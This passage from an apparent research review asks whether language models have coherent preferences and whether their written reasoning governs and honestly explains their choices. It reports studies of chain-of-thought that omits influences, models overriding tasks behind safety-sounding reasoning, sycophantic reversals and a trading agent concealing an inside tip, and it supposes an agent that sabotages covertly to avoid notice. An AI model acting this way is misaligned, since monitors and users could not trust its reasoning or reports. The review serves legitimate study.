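On each occasion the model uses ranking k with probability πₖ. It then picks one of the two people at random with probability αₖ, and otherwise its choice depends on the gap between their scores (θ) in that ranking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adjacent people in each of GPT-OSS's three rankings are 2 points apart and that it picks at random 10% of the time. It will select a person 2 points ahead with probability 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.88, or 84%, and one 4 points behind with probability 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.018,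 or 7%.

| Ranking, from first to last to be sacrificed | Weight | Athlete over executive | Executive over old woman | Old woman over athlete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete, executive, old woman | 20% | 84% | 84% | 7% |
| Executive, old woman, athlete | 40% | 7% | 84% | 84% |
| Old woman, athlete, executive | 40% | 84% | 7% | 84% |
| All three combined | | 53% | 53% | 69% |

The first combined figure is 0.2 × 84 + 0.4 × 7 + 0.4 × 84, or 53%. Like the real choices, the combined choices form a cycle with two weak preferences and one strong one, although no ranking in the table contains a cycle.

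Adding rankings to a formula can always improve its fit to old data, so the researchers set aside a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices on them. The mixture predicted these choices as well as a single ranking or better in most cases, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. The researchers acknowledge that noise affecting several options at once could produce a similar pattern, and that no evidence besides the choices yet confirms that the rankings exist.

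The number of rankings differed greatly between models. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B behaved as if it had a single ranking, which favored protecting children and pregnant women. The older and smaller Gemma 3 12B behaved as if it had about two, and DeepSeek-R1 14B nearly five. The last figure is doubtful because the researchers allowed at most five rankings, and their method was less reliable at recovering that many from artificial data. Describing human answers to the same dilemmas took between two and three rankings, but those answers came from many people rather than from a single respondent, as each model's did.

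DeepSeek-R1 14B also appeared to have several rankings of American cities by population. It put Denver, which is actually nineteenth, third in two of them and forty-first in its most common one. These differences are hard to explain as a conflict of values, and some of the moral rankings might likewise come from confusion about particular cases.

This study did not compare the same model with reasoning off and on. If a model has several rankings, reasoning might make each answer follow one ranking more closely without making the next answer follow the same one. Each answer would then come with a better argument, as with Schelling's smoker, but the choices would be no more consistent with one another.

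### Option order, capability and prices

In at least one experiment, written reasoning made an irrelevant influence stronger. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios described by expected return and risk, answering with a single letter and no reasoning. After the researchers corrected for the order of the options, the models always favoured a portfolio with both a higher return and lower risk, and between 86% and 100% of the triples that could have revealed a cycle were consistent. But adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two changed how strongly the models favoured one of those two, much as the white lottery swayed the students in Ohio.

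The researchers then had four small models explain their reasoning before choosing. Their estimates of position bias, the pull towards an option because of its place in the list, imply these chances of choosing the first of two otherwise equally attractive portfolios:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 93% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 59% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 89% |
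| Qwen 3 8B | 58% | 24% |

All four models moved further from 50%, the score an unbiased model would get. Reasoning also made the models respond more strongly to a portfolio's return, but the effect of position grew faster in every model. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the reasoning text may be a rationalization of a choice that position has already influenced, although the estimates alone cannot show this. Qwen's switch to favouring the second option may have little to do with reasoning, because it also favoured that option without reasoning when the researchers drew the pairs of portfolios at random.

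These results are compatible with the gains on the ladders. The ladder experiment showed every pair in both orders and averaged the answers, which removes much of the effect of position from the score. Most of its models were also larger than Llama 3.1 8B, and all six in the comparison had a built-in reasoning mode, which Llama 3.1 8B lacks. Asking a small model to explain itself may be quite different from running a model trained to reason. Position also matters only when the choice is close. Without reasoning, it decided 42% of choices between portfolios of about equal value and none where one portfolio was better on both counts.

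In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model chose between two questions, mostly real ones from Quora, and then answered the one it chose. More capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences (a correlation of −0.67), which supports Mazeika's finding, here for choices that had at least some consequence.

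Fewer cycles may mean only that the choices were less random. Three options allow eight patterns of choice between pairs, and two of these are cycles, so a model that picks at random will produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. Strong position bias has the same effect when an experimenter shuffles the options. Without the six most position-biased models, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60. In another experiment, on professional tasks such as those of engineers and estate agents, leaving out such models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues reply that a cycle is incoherent whatever its cause. That's fair, but the cause matters for judging whether capable models have better-organised aims or are just less swayed by the order of the options.

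Reasoning could be part of the cause, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of general capability, because the six weakest models all ran without reasoning, while six of the eight strongest ran with reasoning either always on or turned on by the model as needed.

A model's preferences can be free of cycles and still be inconsistent about how much better one option is than another. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving six models a short description of what a person wanted and asking how much that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model answers $500 for flight A and $420 for flight B, and the tickets cost $360 and $300. Flight A then leaves the traveller $140 better off and flight B $120, so B would have to be $20 cheaper to be equally attractive. The researchers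 also asked the models for this price adjustment directly. If the model replied that B could cost $30 more and still be as attractive as A, that answer would favour B, although its earlier answers favoured A.

The two methods gave reliably different amounts in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, and clearly favoured different offers in 2% to 13%. The single set of values that best fit a model's average answers still missed them by about 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments and by 19% to 45% for hotels. The models were guessing what someone else would pay, so these inconsistencies may not reflect their own preferences. Nobody asked people the same questions, and people might also have contradicted themselves. The models' reasoning settings also differed, so the results do not show whether reasoning makes answers more consistent.

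The inconsistency persisted into at least one newer generation of models. Ford and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are newer than the GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in the ladder experiment, and neither gave answers that fitted one set of values. Their developers have since released newer models, which might do better.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

All these experiments ask whether a model's choices agree with each other. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked instead at tasks with a right answer and asked whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time. They split a model's error into two parts:

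error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result falls from the target, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. Suppose two coding agents attempt a task many times, and ten tests check the program each time. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
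|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A always fails the same two tests | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |
| Agent B passes each test on 80% of attempts | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |

Both agents fail a fifth of the tests. Agent B's average result on each test is 0.8, which is 0.2 below the target, so its squared bias is 0.04 and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. For tests like these, error-incoherence is the chance that the agent would pass a test it has just failed if it tried again.

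Hägele and colleagues measured how consistently Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family answered the same questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. These models date from 2025 and have since been superseded. On science questions, coding tasks and multiple-choice questions about AI safety, the models' errors varied more when they had reasoned for longer or taken more actions. When the researchers removed the answer options from the safety questions, answers also varied more when the models reasoned for longer. Sonnet 4 answered a question about its own disconnection differently almost every time.

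Models reason for longer about hard questions, so difficulty might explain the whole pattern. To control for this, the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts still had substantially higher error-incoherence, although their accuracy was about the same. This comparison removes differences in difficulty between questions, but it does not show that the extra reasoning caused the higher error-incoherence. A model that happens to start with an unpromising approach may write more because it is stuck, and then give any of several wrong answers.

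The results for reasoning budgets support this alternative. Some developers let users set how much a model may reason. When the researchers raised this budget, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. This is nearly the opposite of what the paper's headline finding might lead a reader to expect. Hägele and colleagues think that a larger budget helps the model correct its mistakes. They point out that error-incoherence is much more strongly related to natural variation in reasoning length than to the budget, but this does not necessarily mean that length has a stronger effect.

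Averaging several answers to the same question also reduced the variability, as statistical theory predicts. An agent acting in the world often cannot average its attempts this way, because it cannot undo one before making the next.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. On easy questions, their errors were also more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as variable or more so, though this trend was noisy. Calling a model "more incoherent" can be misleading, because error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. If a model's squared bias falls from 0.20 to 0.05 while its variance stays at 0.10, its error-incoherence doubles from 33% to 67%, even though it is no more erratic and its total error has halved.

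The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. This suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to follow a long path to it reliably. The result illustrates how a system could have the right target and still pursue it poorly, but these models are very different from a language model with many possible aims.

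The paper takes its name from an idea that co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in a 2023 blog post. The "hot mess theory" holds that as things become more intelligent, their behaviour gets harder to describe with a single goal. He asked one group of people to rank AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and a separate group to rank them by coherence, so that nobody could adjust one ranking to fit the other. Those ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as less coherent. But the rankings are impressions, and people may see more conflicting aims in a famous person than in an insect partly because they know more about the person.

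Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence supports the resemblance to accidents better than it rules out a wrong goal, because a system with a stable goal can also make variable errors. Agent B, which scores 80%, could be a careless programmer or a saboteur that wants the project to fail and spoils one attempt in five at random to avoid notice. Consistent errors also do not require an unwanted goal. A model that always gives the same wrong half-life for an isotope has a high bias but is probably just misinformed.

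The researchers recognise some of these limits. They can calculate bias only for tasks with a known target, and they believe training gave the models roughly the right objective for the tasks they chose. They expect consistent errors to matter more as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing. They leave detecting hidden goals in open-ended behaviour to future research. That would require a different experiment, in which researchers change the task and check whether the agent's failures keep serving the same end.

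## Whether a model's reasoning governs its actions and reports their causes

A model can make consistent choices even when its stated reasoning doesn't match them. It may give false reasons for its choices, or reason towards one action and take another. Psychologists have documented both failures in people, and researchers have now run versions of their experiments on language models.

### Swapped answers for annotators and models

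*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested choice blindness in people and models doing the same job. Many developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They pay annotators to compare pairs of a chatbot's answers, train a second program (the reward model) to predict which answers annotators prefer, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This method assumes that annotators' choices reflect fairly stable preferences.

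Wu recruited 50 people online, who each compared 20 pairs of answers and explained ten of their choices in writing. For four of those ten, the page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice. They objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 people objected to none. One participant chose an answer that traced Lucifer's title, the morning star, to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

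Most of the written reasons were less clearly invented. Language models sorted them by which answer they described, and Wu reports checking the results by hand:

| What the participant wrote after a swap | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection | 9% |
| Reasons that fitted the answer originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fitted the swapped answer | 21% |
| Reasons too vague to fit either in particular | 35.5% |

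About a fifth of the reasons definitely fitted the wrong answer, much as in the Irish pension study. Some people noticed the swap without saying so, since nine of those who had never objected described it in a questionnaire afterwards. Many participants may have had little preference, since their choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%.

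Wu also trained two small reward models after reversing some of the labels at random. With 10% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer would probably not notice. The average gap between its scores for the better and worse answers halved when about 16% of labels were wrong, while the larger model's gap halved at 33%. But annotation software normally records a choice before anyone explains it, and nobody swaps the answers. The experiment with swapped answers shows that annotators rarely notice a false record of their choice, but it doesn't measure how many records are false in practice.

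The 15 language models took an easier test than the human annotators. Each model picked the better of two answers and gave its reasons. The experimenter replied with a remark such as "Great, so you preferred Response A" when the model had picked B, and the model then had to elaborate. Both answers and the model's choice and reasons were still in the conversation, whereas the human annotators could see only the swapped answer and had to remember the rest. Nine models accepted the false attribution at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

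In a further test, Wu had the models state their first choice without giving reasons. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false attribution 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Three other models also became significantly more likely to accept it, one became less likely, and six caught nearly every false attribution either way. The missing text was the short justification that normally accompanies an answer. Wu removed DeepSeek-R1's longer chain of thought from both versions, so the result does not show what happens when a model loses its chain of thought.

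DeepSeek-R1's previous message, also still in its context, named B, but about half the time the model explained why it preferred A. Wu concludes that some models detect a false attribution by comparing it with their earlier wording, without any real self-monitoring. Another explanation is that the model was being agreeable, which is also a concern in the human experiments. When the experimenter correctly stated the model's choice but called the other answer much better and suggested reconsidering, the median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. Models that firmly correct a false record may therefore still abandon their choice when a user disagrees.

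### Reading a transcript instead of remembering

A person who picks a photograph keeps some memory of it, even if she later accepts the wrong one. This may be why people's pupils widened at swaps they did not report. A model's weights do not change when it answers, so its only record of a choice is the text of the conversation, from which it computes its internal state. An experimenter who edits that text therefore changes the whole record, as if the conjuror had swapped both the photograph and the participant's memory of it.

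A model can therefore catch a false attribution without using any special information about itself. It only has to compare the user's remark with the transcript, and a different model could do that equally well. A person who catches a swapped photograph, by contrast, uses information that a bystander who missed the original choice does not have.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested whether hiding a model's first answer affects how often the model changes it. They asked Gemma 3 12B about the latitude of cities, gave it advice supposedly from another model, and let it answer again. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when the researchers replaced it with "xx". When the first answer was visible and there was no advice, the model never changed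 its answer. So a model can look committed to an answer largely because that answer is still visible to it.

The same dependence on text affects a model's explanations. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) gave two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten. Each model had the same text up to that question in every run, so its internal state was also the same, and no run could have contained a secret choice that the others lacked. If one run answered 3 and another 7, the difference arose when the software drew the answer at random according to the probabilities the model had computed.

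Once a sampled choice was in the transcript, the models stuck to it about 99% of the time when asked again. Their explanations also followed the option drawn. In a run that drew option 3, the model explained why it had chosen 3, though nothing before the draw had favoured 3 more in that run than in any other. This is a purer case of invented reasons than P.S.'s chicken shed explanation, because there was at least a reason for his left hand's choice.

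The models did much better when the prompt stated a choice and a reason for it, such as that the option had an even number. They later gave that reason. Picking an arbitrary number is also close to a worst case for explaining a choice. When a model chooses the same option on nearly every run, its explanation might correctly describe what makes that option attractive, although the explanation alone would not prove it.

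Sampling can also make a model's answer differ from the one it gave the highest probability. Shkolnikov asked the models yes-or-no questions about an equipment log and found that the software sometimes picked the false answer even when the model had given the true one a higher probability. When the settings allowed a false answer, about one in five sampled answers was false. A model that then defended such an answer would be giving reasons for something sampling had selected by chance.

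### What models can report about themselves

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that philosophers use the term *privileged access* for a way of knowing one's own mental states that other people do not have. Researchers testing for it in a model have to check whether the model describes itself better than an outsider with the same evidence could. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It was more accurate than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. But in another experiment, Song and colleagues found that models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

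Some apparent self-knowledge in models is a guess based on the text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes models that wrote a sentence and then estimated their own temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's sampled words are. They generally gave a high figure if the prompt had asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one if it had asked for a "factual" sentence, whatever the true setting. Another model that read the same prompt and sentence could guess just as well.

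More direct tests change a model's internal state without changing the visible text. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), these changes affected whether a model reported an intervention and where it said the intervention was, so its reports depended partly on its internal state. Yet according to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), models cannot reliably distinguish a change to their internal state from a change to their input. They may detect an anomaly without identifying it as internal. Wu cites an experiment by Lindsey in which the best models detected a planted concept only 20% of the time.

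A correct report doesn't establish introspection either. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) relays the concern that a report can match an internal state without depending on it. For example, a model might have learned from its training text that chatbots tend to avoid risk, and accurately describe itself as risk-averse without drawing on anything about its own choices. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. A model's account of its own motives is therefore some evidence about them, but an auditor would need to check it against behaviour.

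### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

A chain of thought might be more informative than an explanation given afterwards, because the model writes it before answering. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models example multiple-choice questions in which the first option was always correct. The models followed this pattern, but their chains of thought gave other reasons for their answers. These results, and experiments by Lanham and colleagues that year, led many researchers to treat chains of thought as possible rationalizations.

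Researchers have since run similar tests on models trained to reason. They plant a hint about the answer in the prompt, check that it changes the model's answer, and then look for a mention of it in the chain of thought. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that, in 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, reasoning models rarely mentioned the hints that had influenced them. It also describes a 2026 result from Mirtaheri and Belkin, who used probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would use the hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes could predict this as accurately as another language model that had read the entire chain of thought.

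Models also omit things from their reasoning in different ways. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) classified the reasoning of models that had overridden their assigned task. GPT-4o mostly discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the override. A Claude Sonnet model more often replaced the task with responsible-looking reasoning about safety. A reader who didn't have the original instruction would see nothing wrong. But when a model explicitly reasoned towards doing the task faithfully, it almost always did so.

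Reasoning that omits a hint may still affect the model's answer. Suppose a hint points to answer B, and the model writes a plausible argument for B without mentioning the hint, then answers B. The hint may well have produced the argument, which then helped produce the answer. In that case, the chain of thought governs the answer but gives a misleading account of its cause. A monitor who reads it could correctly predict what the model will do next but be wrong about why.

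### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

A model's own writing can affect its later answers even when the experimenter tells it to disregard what it wrote. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) adapted the classic dissonance experiment for GPT-4o. The model wrote an essay for Vladimir Putin, against him, or about a statistical topic, and then rated Putin on four scales. The researchers described the ratings as an unrelated task and asked for answers based on broad knowledge of Putin and the world. In half of the main experiment's 900 runs, they told the model which essay to write, and in the other half they said it could choose but that one kind would be more useful to them.

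The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations from the overall mean, with positive numbers more favourable to Putin.

| Essay | Ordered | "Free choice" |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Statistics | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

GPT-4o rated Putin more favourably after writing an essay praising him and less favourably after writing one criticising him. The ratings differed by 1.76 when the researchers ordered the essay and by 2.32 when they offered a choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that the essay might influence the ratings simply by being in the conversation, but argue that this would not explain why the choice widened the gap. They had Claude 3.5 rate the essays, and differences in quality did not account for the effect of choice. They conclude that GPT-4o shows an analogue of the human drive for consistency.

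Even on their interpretation, about three-quarters of the gap appeared without any choice. In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins and colleagues found that an essay shifted GPT-4o's ratings whether or not the model had written it. They add that irrelevant features of a prompt can have large and unintuitive effects, so the model could respond differently to the wording about choice without having anything like a self. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say they claimed only that the model mimics dissonance. They also say new data refute the criticism about authorship.

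Other research supports the idea that surrounding text accounts for much of the effect. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that sentences in the context shift models' later answers and opinions, and that accuracy can fall even when the added text is the model's own earlier response. But the effect is not automatic. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026), a basic simulated agent with no theory of attitude change built in did not change its attitude in any condition.

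Lehr and colleagues also report that the effects were far larger than those in experiments on people. This comparison means little, because the standard deviation for GPT-4o reflects variation between runs of one model, while in a human experiment it reflects differences between people. The effect of choice is odder, because the large replication found no significant effect of this kind in people. GPT-4o fit the textbook account of human behavior better than the replication's participants did, and it may have learned that pattern from its training text.

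### Advice that departs from stated values

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested whether reasoning before acting makes a model act in line with the values it states. The test used VALDI, a framework built around 4,941 requests for advice. For each request, a model first stated whether the advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. It then advised the user twice, first immediately ("fast") and then after four steps of written reasoning ("slow"). Another language model judged which values the advice expressed.

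The researchers scored the match between the ratings and the advice from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to the three possible ratings. These are the scores on 500 requests:

| | Fast | Slow | Random ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

Reasoning made the advice match the ratings less closely in three models and slightly more closely in Gemini. In every case the match was better than chance but far from perfect. Rakshit and colleagues call this pseudo-deliberation, reasoning that looks principled but doesn't bring conduct into line with stated values. In GPT-4o, values such as power, achievement and stimulation often appeared in the reasoning but not in the advice, while security and universalism more often appeared in both.

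The drop is small. In GPT-4o's results on the full set of requests, the average distance between ratings and advice rose from 0.1685 without reasoning to 0.1785 with it. If moving from "encourage" to "neutral" counts as one step, that is a rise from 3.37 to 3.57 steps, added up over all ten values. The judge could also easily have misread some of the advice, since its agreement with human annotators was about 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

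More seriously, nobody asked the models to follow their ratings. The prompts for advice defined the ten values but didn't include the ratings the model had given, so the slow condition tested whether general reasoning happens to produce advice that matches an earlier questionnaire answer. The scoring also treats a value that the advice doesn't mention as neutral. A model that considered the user's wish for excitement but decided that paying the rent mattered more would lose points for leaving excitement out, even though deliberation is supposed to involve weighing values against each other.

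### Moves in a maze

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, obtained a more favourable result for reasoning in a much simpler world. Their agent, the model gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a nine-by-nine grid. It saw the whole grid as text at every step and moved left, right, up or down. Over 3,194 decisions, the researchers compared the moves it made after reasoning with those it made when forced to answer immediately.

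They used probes to estimate where the agent "believed" it was and whether it had the key. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer from its moves how much it valued each situation. The *belief-action gap* is the value the agent gives up by not making the best move according to those estimates:

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move taken

Suppose the probes give a 70% chance that the agent is beside the door and a 30% chance that it is in a corridor. Moving right is worth 2 from the door and 0 from the corridor, while moving up is worth 1 from either. Moving right has an expected value of 1.4, so an agent that moves up has a gap of 0.4. If the agent had known its position, it could have moved right from the door and up from the corridor, for an expected value of 1.7, which is 0.3 more than it could expect without knowing.

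| Average per decision | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Cost of uncertainty | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total | 0.681 | 0.582 |

The gap fell by 43%, but some of that drop may come from the method. The probes were less precise about the agent's position after reasoning. A vaguer estimate tends to shrink the gap by itself, because averaging over many possible positions makes the four moves look more alike. The total, which does not shrink automatically like this, fell by only 15%. In situations the probes had not seen in training, the total barely changed, from 0.700 to 0.670. The researchers also inferred the agent's values separately for the two conditions, so they did not measure both gaps against exactly the same preferences.

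The evidence that the written reasoning controls the move is stronger, because it does not depend on these estimates. In 396 cases, the researchers took the start of the agent's reasoning from one situation, inserted it after the description of another, and made the agent choose a move. The agent gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that belonged with the inserted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made in the described situation.

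A single sentence could have a similar effect. The researchers interrupted the reasoning and added a statement that the agent's second-favourite move was correct. This always changed the agent's preferred move when the probability of the move it would eventually have made was below 0.7, and still changed it in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed it in only 9.6% of cases. The agent had to answer immediately, so the experiment does not show whether it would have noticed the error if allowed to keep reasoning.

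So text controls the agent's moves even when the text doesn't suit the situation. The agent usually settled on a move long before it finished reasoning. Its preferred move stopped changing at a median of 49% of the way through. Where the researchers could identify a sentence in which the agent committed to a move, its preference had almost always settled before that sentence, typically about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) earlier. Some of the later reasoning may therefore justify a decision the agent has already made.

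Better information about the maze explained few of the agent's changes of mind. When the agent switched its preferred move, its answers to questions about its current situation went from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, in only 2.1% of cases. In three examples, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into the wall.

### How reasoning can steer an action without serving a stated value

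These results are compatible because the two experiments test different things. VALDI compares a model's advice with values it stated separately. The maze study shows that reasoning can direct an action, but it infers the agent's values from its moves, so the agent never stated a value that those moves could contradict.

Suppose a user asks whether to leave a dull but secure job. A model rates security as something to encourage, then reasons for four paragraphs about boredom and independence and advises the user to resign. That reasoning may have completely governed the advice, yet the advice contradicts the model's rating.

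Even an objective stated in the same prompt can influence a model without governing it. Shkolnikov had his two models play a trading agent that had used an inside tip and then had to report to a manager. When concealing the tip protected the agent's gains, telling it to maximise quarterly returns made Gemma 12 percentage points more inclined to conceal, and Qwen 9 points. When concealment would forfeit the gains, the instruction should have made an agent pursuing returns less inclined to conceal, but it made Gemma and Qwen more inclined to do so, by 3 and 4 points respectively. Shkolnikov treats this as exploratory, because the models did not reliably pass checks on whether they understood the payoffs.

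The two main studies also used different models and tasks, which could explain some of the contrast. A model choosing among four possible moves has much less room to fail to act on the conclusion of its reasoning than a model giving open-ended advice.

Rakshit and colleagues tried to close their gap by having other models compare GPT-4o's output with its stated ratings and revise it. Rewriting the finished advice up to twice raised the match from 0.451 to 0.577. Revising only the reasoning and then generating new advice raised it from 0.432 to 0.444. The same judging method guided the revisions and scored them, which favours the rewritten advice, but people also tended to prefer the revised versions in blind comparisons. One likely reason revising the reasoning helped less is that the model can still recommend many things after a corrected paragraph about security, whereas rewriting the advice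 changes the recommendation itself.

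## Whether the human results carry over to language-model agents

People reason in words from childhood and still act from conflicting motives, so it is tempting to predict the same of language models. The prediction rests on an argument by analogy:

1. Verbal reflection leaves human motivation fragmented.
2. It does so because the system that explains a person's conduct has poor access to what drives that conduct, and little control over it.
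3. Language models that reason in text have the same weakness.
4. So reasoning in text will leave their motivation fragmented too.

The evidence supports a modest form of the claim about people. Ethics professors behave much like their colleagues, and Benjamin's students lost much of their new consistency within a month. But nobody has followed people who reflect a lot and people who reflect little over many years to compare how consistent their goals are. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against a large, quick effect of ordinary reflection than against a slow one.

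The explanation is shakier. Poor access accounts for P.S. and his shovel, but Schelling's smoker knows why he is going to the shop. He lacks control. On Ainslie's theory, this is because he discounts the future steeply, which self-knowledge alone would not change. Benjamin's students had both access and control for an afternoon, since they could see their conflicting choices and fix them with a click, but they had no way to make the result last. If people stay fragmented mainly because cravings return and conclusions fade, an agent with no cravings and a permanent record of its conclusions might not stay fragmented.

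Models seem to share people's poor access to the causes of their own behavior, since their reports about themselves are unreliable. They learned to explain behavior from text written by people, much of it self-justification, so they can produce plausible reasons whether or not those reasons are true. The analogy is weakest on how much reasoning controls action. Someone who has talked himself into going for a run may still not go, whereas a model computes its next action from a text that includes its own reasoning. In the maze experiment, when reasoning from a different situation was copied into the text, it usually determined the model's move.

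That control may last only until the session ends. Unless developers train the model on its reasoning or the agent saves its conclusions in notes, the heuristics in its weights will guide its behavior again in the next session, much as a person's old habits can persist after they resolve to change.

### Training on successful reasoning

Outcome-based reinforcement learning strengthens rewarded acts, much as habit learning does in people, but it also strengthens the reasoning that came before each success.

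Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, examined whether such training helps a model act on what it knows. They used the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player has 50 turns and several buttons, each paying random amounts around its own hidden average. The player has to balance pressing the button that has paid best so far against trying others that may be better. One well-known method gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest:

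score = average payout so far + √(2 × ln t / n)

Here *t* is the number of presses so far and *n* is the number of times the player has pressed that button. Suppose a player has pressed blue 4 times for an average of 0.49 and green 7 times for an average of 0.79. Blue scores 1.58 and green 1.62. An unpressed button counts as having an infinite score because *n* is zero, so the method tries every button once before repeating any.

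The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 27B to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of cases. When it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time (64% in the paper's introduction). In one transcript, the model had tried only blue and green. It wrote that the other buttons had infinite scores, then wrote that green had the highest score and that this was "high enough to warrant another try". Schelling's smoker similarly accepts the rule but finds a reason why tonight is an exception.

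Schmied and colleagues trained the smaller 2B and 9B versions on their own reasoning, using the rewards from the buttons they chose. Both made better choices afterwards. Before training, when the 2B model's history showed the same button pressed over and over, it tended to press that button again even if the rewards were poor. This looks a lot like a habit, similar to the regular cinema-goers' eating of stale popcorn. With ten repeats or fewer, training reduced how often the model chose the repeated button from 70% to 35%, but the tendency remained strong with many repeats.

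The reasoning mattered to this training. A 2B model trained to answer without reasoning barely matched an untrained one that reasoned. But a model could also learn a good strategy without putting it into words. Models trained to imitate only an expert player's button presses did about as well as models also trained on the player's calculations.

The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the gap between knowing and doing. That may be true, but they measured the gap only in the 27B model, which they had not trained this way. The training might have taught the smaller models to act on their reasoning, to reason better, or to try more buttons regardless of what they had written. The Gemma 2 models are also small and old by current standards.

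Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGuide*, aimed at the same gap by scoring a plan and its execution separately. Their small model drafts a plan for finding an answer in a scientific paper, then carries it out with a series of searches. The trained agents became more efficient without losing accuracy. But the execution score depends only on whether the final answer is right, so a model that abandoned its plan and still found the answer would get the full execution score. This kind of training encourages a model to do what it said it would only when that helps it succeed.

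### Whether reward merges separate dispositions

A model could learn to follow its reasoning everywhere and still reason towards different ends in different situations. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. The researchers taught a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the opposite. At first the model answered as each about half the time. The researchers then rewarded it for correct answers to A questions only. Its accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, but on the same questions labelled B it fell from 40% to zero, because the model now always answered as Alice.

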